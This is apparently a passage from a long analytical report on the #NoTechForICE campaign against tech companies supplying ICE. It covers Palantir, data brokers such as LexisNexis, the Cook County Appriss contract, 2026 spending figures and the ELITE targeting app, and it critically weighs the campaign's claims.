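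Palantir presented its resistance to pressure as a selling point. In its IPO filing, the company repeatedly suggested that critics had treated it unfairly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palantir files for IPO with manifesto against Silicon Valley surveillance* (2020). Fortune (2020) reported that executives did not answer questions about ICE that investors submitted for a presentation that September. The campaign's theory fit McKinsey much better because McKinsey had many corporate clients.

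Rodriguez also claims that, "at least for a time," Mijente made it difficult for Palantir to recruit college graduates, but she gives no figures for applications or rejected offers. Discontent among Palantir's employees is better documented. More than 200 of them wrote to Karp in 2018, and he acknowledged the later resignations. Some students surely stayed away too, but Palantir doubled its small Denver staff within months of the move, and nothing in the public record shows a shortage serious enough to slow its work for ICE.

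ICE renewed Palantir's case management contract in 2019 and awarded the company another $30 million in April 2025, according to a new foreword to *American Dragnet* (2022), a Georgetown study of ICE surveillance.

The campaign may well have influenced which ICE work Palantir would accept. In 2020 the company said it had "purposefully" declined to contract with ERO, the deportation branch, because of the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement." The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* cites this position and calls the company's reported expansion into ERO's operations a "stark reversal." Even in 2020, the refusal offered limited protection because ERO was already using ICM.

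### The turn to data brokers

During the Biden administration, the campaign gave more attention to data brokers, especially LexisNexis. Organizers could put pressure on brokers in ways that wouldn't work on Palantir. LexisNexis sells legal research to universities, so law students could protest against a product they used themselves, and students across the country did so, according to Borderless Magazine. Brokers also get records from state and local governments, where organizers had a better chance of winning a vote than in Congress.

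LexisNexis had a contract worth up to $22.1 million to give ICE access to names, addresses, court records, phone data and real-time jail bookings. ICE searched the LexisNexis database more than 1.2 million times between March and September 2021, according to records that Just Futures Law obtained. ICE's Chicago office ran over 13,000 of the searches and generated about 1,800 reports.

*American Dragnet* shows that ICE could get the records of more than 218 million utility customers through Thomson Reuters, another broker. ICE could automatically learn the new addresses of three in four American adults when they moved and connected gas, electricity, phone or internet service. In a marketing letter, Thomson Reuters promoted utility records as a way to find people "not easily traceable via traditional sources."

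The study also has an example of how brokers get around sanctuary rules. Soon after Oregon lawmakers stopped the state from disclosing data to ICE, its motor vehicle department agreed to sell its license records to Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the two main brokers supplying ICE with driver data. In Washington State, officials cut off ICE's access to a state-run driver database, and DHS searches of a separate network nearly doubled. These cases support Mijente's argument that sanctuary rules need to cover private companies, but they also suggest that ICE may find another source when a state closes one.

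### Can ICE buy its way around a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment generally requires the police to get a judge's warrant before a search. González argued in January 2026 that data tracking had made the amendment "optional for agencies like ICE," because an agency has little reason to seek a warrant for information it can buy (quoted in Tucson Spotlight's *Tech firms' ICE ties spotlighted by #NoTechForICE campaign*).

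The most relevant Supreme Court ruling is Carpenter v. United States, from June 2018. Under older decisions, people largely lost Fourth Amendment protection for records they had shared with a business. In Carpenter, the court made an exception for phone companies' location records. It held, 5–4, that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of those records because they can reveal so much about a person's life.

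The court called its decision narrow and left the rules for ordinary business records unchanged. It did not consider purchases, because the government had used a court order to make the phone companies hand over the data. The decision therefore left open whether the same protection applies when a company willingly sells location data. Supporters of the purchases can say that a voluntary sale compels nobody. Critics reply that the person tracked loses just as much privacy either way.

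González's argument is therefore strongest for location data and weaker for the addresses, utility accounts and jail bookings at the center of the LexisNexis campaign. ICE usually didn't need a warrant for those records, because it could ask for them or issue an administrative subpoena, which doesn't require a judge's approval. Buying them mainly removes the chance that a city or county will refuse. Agents still need a judge's warrant or someone's consent to enter a home, regardless of what data ICE buys.

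LexisNexis has defended its contract as a public safety tool and has said that ICE does not use it to remove people unless they pose a serious threat. The Chicago records cast doubt on that claim, since ICE's office there ran its 13,000 searches for civil immigration enforcement. They don't disprove it, because civil cases can involve people with serious convictions.

Mijente, Just Futures Law and other groups sued LexisNexis in August 2022 under Illinois privacy and consumer protection laws. A Cook County judge dismissed the case in April 2024, ruling that the plaintiffs lacked standing and had not shown sufficient grounds for their claims.

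### Cook County and the Appriss contract

Cook County's 2011 ordinance barred the county from helping with detainers, which include requests to tell ICE when a jail is about to release someone, and from spending its resources on immigration enforcement. The county's *Executive Order 2025-1* (2025) quotes the ordinance's exceptions for criminal warrants and law enforcement purposes unrelated to immigration.

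Since 2015, however, the sheriff had been sending real-time jail data to Appriss, which runs the VINE alert system and belongs to the credit bureau Equifax. South Side Weekly, a Chicago newspaper, reported that a "risk solutions" clause in the contract let Appriss share the data with other companies, including LexisNexis, which put it into Accurint, a database that ICE searches. Mijente had found the same kind of gap in Colorado.

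Activists had been asking how ICE found people. Rodriguez told the paper that in 2022 agents pulled a man named Francisco from his North Side home while he was showering, and that his friends wondered how the agents knew he was there. His arrest prompted the records request that revealed the 13,000 searches, but the records do not show how ICE found him. Laura Rivera, an attorney at Just Futures Law, said that ICE does not have to record which tool led it to someone, and that a person's case file usually omits this.

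Alma Anaya, a county commissioner, got the board to hold a hearing on July 27, 2022. Mijente and Just Futures Law testified about the contracts, and about half a dozen county agencies described their data sharing, according to ICIRR, the state's main immigrant rights coalition. Just Futures Law asked the county to ban indirect sharing with ICE and audit its existing contracts. In 2023, with González's support, Anaya introduced an amendment to the 2011 ordinance, but the loophole remained.

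The Appriss contract came up for renewal in October 2024. An official from the State's Attorney's Office, which holds the contract, told the board that Equifax had warned of a higher price if the county cut off ICE's access. He also said Appriss had promised in writing not to share the jail data with ICE through LexisNexis. South Side Weekly asked for a copy of that promise and got no response. The board renewed the contract for a year without changes, even though New York had a contract with Appriss that lacked the clause.

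Claudia Marchan, a plaintiff in the LexisNexis lawsuit, testified at that meeting. Although she had never been arrested, the company's 46-page file on her included her full Social Security number and details about her relatives. Her case shows how much a broker can collect, but it is a poor argument for changing this contract. Rivera thought the data probably came from sources such as utility bills and mortgage filings, which the county does not control through Appriss.

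A year later, with immigration raids under way in Chicago, the board renewed the contract again by seven votes to none, with ten commissioners voting "present." Cook County's *Contract No. 2185-18626 Amendment No. 2* added a sentence requiring Appriss to ensure that its customers do not give ICE access to the jail data. The price rose by 2.9 percent, in line with inflation, so the new requirement apparently didn't cause the price increase that Equifax had warned about.

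The change is a real but limited gain. The sentence names only ICE, and the amendment gives the county no right to check what Appriss's customers do with the data. The county may review Appriss's security policies once a year, at its own expense. The start date has not been filled in and still reads "[Effective Date]."

Rivera's main objection was that other agencies could still buy the data and pass it to ICE. In South Side Weekly's *Cook County Board Reapproves Contract with ICE-Linked Data Firm as Raids Sweep* (2025), González agreed that the county had tried to keep the data from ICE, "but sadly, it's not enough." She wanted the county both to remove the clause and to amend the ordinance.

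Unzueta, who testified alongside Shah in July 2026, said that it had taken ten years for elected officials even to learn of the loophole and that advocates were "only now" near closing it. On October 21, with ten days left on the Appriss contract, Anaya and the board's president, Toni Preckwinkle, announced legislation to stop data brokers from selling personal information they acquire under county contracts, and to prohibit its release for immigration enforcement. *Cook County proposes banning data sales to ICE* (Talamonti, 2026) reports that the legislation would also let people sue companies that break the rule. The 2025 sentence has no such enforcement mechanism.

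## The organizers' later roles and the campaign under the second Trump administration

By the time Unzueta and Shah testified in July 2026, González had left Mijente's staff but was still working on the campaign. She had been Mijente's policy director before becoming the first head of programs at MediaJustice, which organizes around media and technology. MediaJustice's announcement of her appointment is undated, but the Guardian used her new title by September 2025. MediaJustice's staff page still listed her in that role in June 2026.

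Tucson Spotlight, covering a campaign event on January 22, 2026, nevertheless called her "Mijente's Jacinta González" and described her as the campaign's leader. Most likely she was working elsewhere and speaking for a campaign she had helped build. The article is also out of date in listing FALCON among the tools Palantir sells to ICE, which had announced in 2022 that it would replace FALCON with a tool built in-house.

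At MediaJustice, González reports to Steven Renderos, who had urged activists at Take Back Tech to enlist tech companies' investors and staff. Her job covers movement building, communications and political education, and in her statement on taking it, she stressed "educating our communities on reclaiming media and technology." The group's agenda is broader than pressing ICE's suppliers. Its plans for 2025 included research on how tech companies enable "state violence," and it warned about data centers that drain local resources (MediaJustice, 2025).

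In Tucson, González's argument was still mainly about profit. She said that private detention companies had made billions from holding immigrants and that the tech industry had now found the same business "incredibly lucrative." She urged students to keep protesting at recruitment fairs and urged residents to get their cities to drop Flock cameras, which record passing license plates.

Franco had no visible part in the campaign's 2026 report or the July hearing, and it is unclear whether she still runs Mijente.

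### Mijente's new spokespeople

In her March 2025 op-ed for The Nation, Rodriguez defended the old strategy of hurting companies economically as a way of "throwing sand in the gears of institutional cruelty." But she wrote that shame was "apparently considered obsolete in Silicon Valley," pointing to the tech executives who had stood with Trump at the inauguration. This is a problem for the campaign, which targeted Amazon in 2018 partly because the company had a brand to protect. A company that wants the administration's favor has a reason to keep an ICE contract even if it earns little from it.

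Unzueta, now Mijente's political director, spoke for the group at the July hearing. Another witness, Jesse Franzblau of the National Immigrant Justice Center, called it a "shadow hearing," meaning that members of Congress held it without the authority of an official committee and so could not compel a company to send a witness or hand over documents. Representative Delia Ramirez, in her *Opening Statement*, gave the hearing the same title as the campaign's new report and closed by calling for Congress to abolish ICE and dismantle DHS. The hearing publicized the report but did little to test its claims.

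### "The Tech Behind ICE"

Mijente, Just Futures Law and the Surveillance Resistance Lab released "The Tech Behind ICE: Oligarchs, Immigration Enforcement, and the Threat to Democracy" on June 23, 2026. Shah and Mizue Aizeki, the lab's director, co-wrote it and had also worked on the 2018 report. In an interview with Jackson (2026), in *ICE and the Architecture of Authoritarianism*, Shah said González was also an author. Unzueta contributed to the 2026 report.

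The groups used federal award records to track ICE and CBP contracts with 11 surveillance companies from 2013 to 2026. The awards doubled between 2024 and 2025 to just over $310 million, then reached $513 million in 2026, according to Akram-Boshar's *New Report Highlights Growing Partnership Between Surveillance Tech and ICE* (2026). They also found that DHS uses a billion-dollar program to fund companies while they develop surveillance products, which helps create the market it buys from.

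The report covers much more technology than its predecessor. #NoTechForICE's *ICE's Top 10 Surveillance Technologies*, a summary for organizers, ranges from data brokers to border drones. Shah credits González with a simple explanation of how the parts connect: brokers collect the data, companies like Palantir turn it into lists of targets, and agents use tools such as phone hacking and facial recognition.

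The campaign originally demanded that companies cancel their contracts with ICE, but ICE can get information from some of these tools without a contract. For instance, ICE has no contract with Flock, but local police have searched Flock's camera data for ICE thousands of times. A city can stop that by removing the cameras or restricting who may search the data.

### Why two totals of about half a billion dollars differ

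In March 2026, WIRED published its own count of what ICE and CBP spent on four large technology companies. Its total is coincidentally almost the same as the groups' figure for 2026.

| | "The Tech Behind ICE" | WIRED |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $513 million | At least $515 million |
| Period | First four months of 2026 | January 2023 to early 2026 |
| Companies | 11 surveillance companies, including Palantir and Anduril | Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Palantir |
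| What it counts | Contract awards | Payments and obligations, including sales through resellers |

Guerrero, a journalist writing for Prism, gives the four-month period and reports that awards in those months exceeded the 2025 total by 65 percent, which matches the rise from $310 million to $513 million. Multiplying the new figure by three to estimate a full year would be a mistake, because a few large orders can make up most of the total in a short period.

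Most of the spending probably went to Anduril, a defense contractor that received $363.4 million from CBP in the first half of 2026 for border surveillance towers. If all of that fell within the first four months, it made up about 70 percent of the total. The jump in spending therefore reflects border surveillance more than how ICE finds people in Chicago or Minneapolis.

It is harder to tell whether the $513 million is committed money. Federal spending data generally records obligations, which are an agency's promises to spend, as *American Dragnet* explains in describing its own count. A contract ceiling, the most an agency may spend under an agreement, can be far higher. For example, ICE's 15 contracts in 2025 with companies that track people down totaled about $55 million but could grow to more than $1 billion. The groups did not simply add up ceilings, because the $513 million is too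 small to include the full value of this year's $1 billion purchase agreement between DHS and Palantir.

The Palantir figures are somewhat uncertain, though. According to the fuller version of Akram-Boshar's article, the groups found $81 million from ICE in 2025 and another $97 million in 2026, for a total of $178 million. WIRED found $121.9 million for a period starting two years earlier. ICE may have placed large orders in the weeks between the two counts. Otherwise, the groups must have counted more broadly than WIRED did. The $513 million is probably mostly committed money, but it should not be read as money the companies have already received.

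At the hearing, Unzueta said Palantir had "received" more than $1.8 billion in federal contracts since 2025, a sum that included the $1 billion agreement. That agreement lets ICE and CBP buy Palantir's tools without competitive bidding, but Palantir earns money from it only as they place orders.

WIRED's count is a minimum because it leaves out purchases whose public descriptions do not mention the companies or their main products. Amazon had the largest share, with at least $209 million, about three-quarters of it from CBP. Microsoft followed with at least $175 million. Palantir earned the most from ICE, which gives some support to the campaign's recent descriptions of Palantir, without Amazon, as the "backbone" of ICE's data surveillance.

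The agencies usually bought Microsoft, Amazon and Google products through resellers. WIRED could not tell whether the three companies always knew who the final customer was. A company that sells through resellers may have no ICE contract to cancel and would instead have to restrict what its resellers sell.

### ImmigrationOS and ELITE

ImmigrationOS, short for Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, is a Palantir platform that ICE ordered in April 2025 for $30 million. ICE wanted it to help choose whom to deport and to track people who leave the country, including those who go on their own. According to the campaign's summary, the platform combines Social Security files, tax data and license plate records to give ICE "near real-time visibility" into migrants' movements. ICE was promised this visibility, but there is little public evidence of how well the platform works.

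Much more is known about ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), an app for officers in the field. It gathers addresses from government agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services, and from other sources. It uses AI to extract addresses from hard-to-search documents such as warrants and rap sheets. Officers see possible targets on a map and can open a file on each person, with a "confidence score" that estimates whether the person lives at the address but not whether ICE has legal grounds for an arrest.

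ICE officers described the ELITE app under oath in a lawsuit over warrantless arrests in Portland, Oregon. Franzblau, summarizing their testimony, said they use it like Google Maps to see how many people with an "immigration nexus" are thought to be in an area. The term can cover any past contact with immigration officials, so a cluster on the map may include people ICE has no basis to deport. The testimony is good evidence that officers use ELITE to decide where to go, but it does not show how many arrests result or how many would have happened anyway.

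The app was first used in June 2025, according to DHS documents. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that it appeared on deportation officers' phones during the enforcement surge in Minneapolis the following winter. Five ICE officials in different regions said it now comes standard on those phones. ICE had just added more than 12,000 employees, and new officers could use the app before their background checks were complete. Deportation officers belong to ERO, so Palantir can no longer tell critics, as it did in 2018, that it works only for criminal investigators.

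Palantir told WIRED that ELITE and ImmigrationOS share "the same core infrastructure," which suggests they are closer to two parts of one product than to separate systems. DHS did not answer WIRED's questions, and neither DHS nor Palantir responded to Loftus. DHS's fullest public defense is in its own documentation, where it states that officers "review and validate the AI-driven outputs" before acting. Nothing published shows how often officers reject an address or how often the app is wrong.

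Loftus reports that DHS never published a privacy assessment for ELITE, although the law requires one. This makes the campaign's research harder, since its earlier findings about Palantir drew heavily on such assessments. Outsiders studying ELITE have had to rely on court testimony, leaks and brief official descriptions.

According to Shah, Karp has argued to investors that Palantir's products are the best protection for the Fourth Amendment. Shah called this an after-the-fact justification. Software can limit what each user sees and keep a record of searches. But ICE decides who gets an account, and it gave accounts to people it had not finished vetting.

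Later reports suggest that ICE's use of Palantir is still expanding. In August 2026, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported on records indicating that ICE wants to send LexisNexis data into a Palantir system, which would link two companies the campaign has long treated as separate targets. In October, *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* (McKay, 2026) described a proposed class action in Maine alleging that DHS agents had stored files in ICM on people who observed ICE operations. If the allegation is true, it will be some of the best evidence for the groups' warning that tools built for immigration enforcement spread to other uses.

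### From profit to power

In 2018 the campaign presented tech companies as contractors that lobbied for business and hired former officials. Unzueta told the July hearing that "this is no longer just about profit. It is about power." The introduction to #NoTechForICE's *The Tech Behind ICE* describes "tech oligarchs" as "merging their corner offices with our federal government." Aizeki told Jackson that the revolving door still exists, but that executives are now "calling the shots."

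The clearest example is Antoine McCord, who became DHS's chief information officer and chief AI officer in March 2025. McCord came from Anduril and also leads the office that manages the department's fingerprints and face scans, according to Jacobin's *Big Tech Oversees Itself at Homeland Security* (2026). Aizeki says McCord still holds half a million dollars in Anduril stock. This is a serious conflict of interest, given how much CBP has awarded the company, but it does not prove that McCord steered any of that money to Anduril.

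The groups also count at least three senior officials as part of Peter Thiel's network: Jacob Helberg at the State Department, federal chief information officer Gregory Barbaccia, and Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios. None works at DHS, so any influence they have on deportations is indirect.

Elon Musk fits the argument better. He led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which reportedly oversaw the creation of a DHS database linking records from agencies such as the Social Security Administration and the tax service. In that case, a tech executive used government authority to change what immigration agents could see. But Trump gave him that authority, and the database served a deportation policy that Trump had campaigned on.

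Political spending is weaker evidence that these companies run immigration policy. *ICE's Favorite Companies Pumped More Than $12 Million In Political Dollars* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that Karp gave $1 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee supporting Trump, in late 2024. Palantir and SpaceX accounted for nearly a third of the 2025 lobbying spending that the groups examined. Such spending can buy access, but companies that ran immigration policy would have less need to lobby. Aizeki herself found it striking that companies so important to the government still spend so much to persuade it.

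Anduril and Palantir also depend on the government. Aizeki says Anduril gets 80 percent of its revenue from federal contracts, and Rodriguez says Palantir gets half of its from government. A hostile administration could badly damage either company.

A better argument for corporate power is that ICE has struggled to replace Palantir, because a supplier that is hard to replace has bargaining power even if none of its former employees work in government. The agency built a tool called RAVEn to replace FALCON and hosted it at least partly on Amazon's servers. Palantir told WIRED that RAVEn "is no longer serviceable" after problems with cost and function. Palantir has an interest in that account, but it has some outside support. In a House version of the 2026 DHS spending bill, lawmakers complained that HSI was more than a year late with required briefings on RAVEn.

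Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, sees a related danger in automation. In *The Dangers of Privatized, Automated Immigration Enforcement* (McBrien, Sharma and Patja, 2026), she describes privatized enforcement as "a code-based Leviathan" with a veneer of legality. On this view, the danger is that private code comes to shape government decisions, whatever its makers' politics.

The power argument can also understate the role of elected officials. According to Franzblau, Congress gave ICE and CBP about $140 billion in 2025 and another $70 billion in June 2026, and the agencies still had about $100 billion of the 2025 money. Shah told Jackson that their budget had grown from $9.3 billion in 2002 to $170 billion, "almost a 2,000% increase." Her figures give an increase of about 1,700 percent and appear to compare one year's budget with money meant to last several years, but the growth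 is still enormous. Unzueta blamed both parties for it, saying that Democrats and Republicans had "invested billions of taxpayer dollars into deportations."

### Congress, cities and workers

Unzueta asked Congress to investigate companies like Palantir and to defund the agencies that buy from them. Shah wanted limits on no-bid contracts and told Jackson that lawmakers should question tech executives about how their products work. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms may make official hearings more likely. Defunding is much less likely while Trump can veto spending bills, and the agencies already have money that Congress has approved.

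Shah was more hopeful about cities. More than 30 had decided to end their contracts with Flock, she said, and Dayton, Ohio, had covered its cameras with garbage bags. She recommended trying several approaches, from canceling a contract to rewriting it, because there were too few examples to know which worked best. Local governments can stop collecting data that ICE can use, whoever controls Washington. But she also warned that the administration had set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, which could threaten state limits on sharing data.

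Tech workers have also continued to object to their companies' work for immigration agencies. After federal agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, some Palantir employees questioned the company's work for ICE. Karp responded with a video that disclosed very little, and the company offered more information to employees who signed a nondisclosure agreement. In February, Amazon employees joined a protest outside the company's Seattle headquarters, and more than 800 Google employees signed a petition asking their company to disclose and cancel its contracts with ICE and CBP. By WIRED's minimum count, Google had earned about $8 million from the two agencies in three years. Dropping the work would therefore cost it little money directly, and the larger risk might be angering an administration whose favor it wants.
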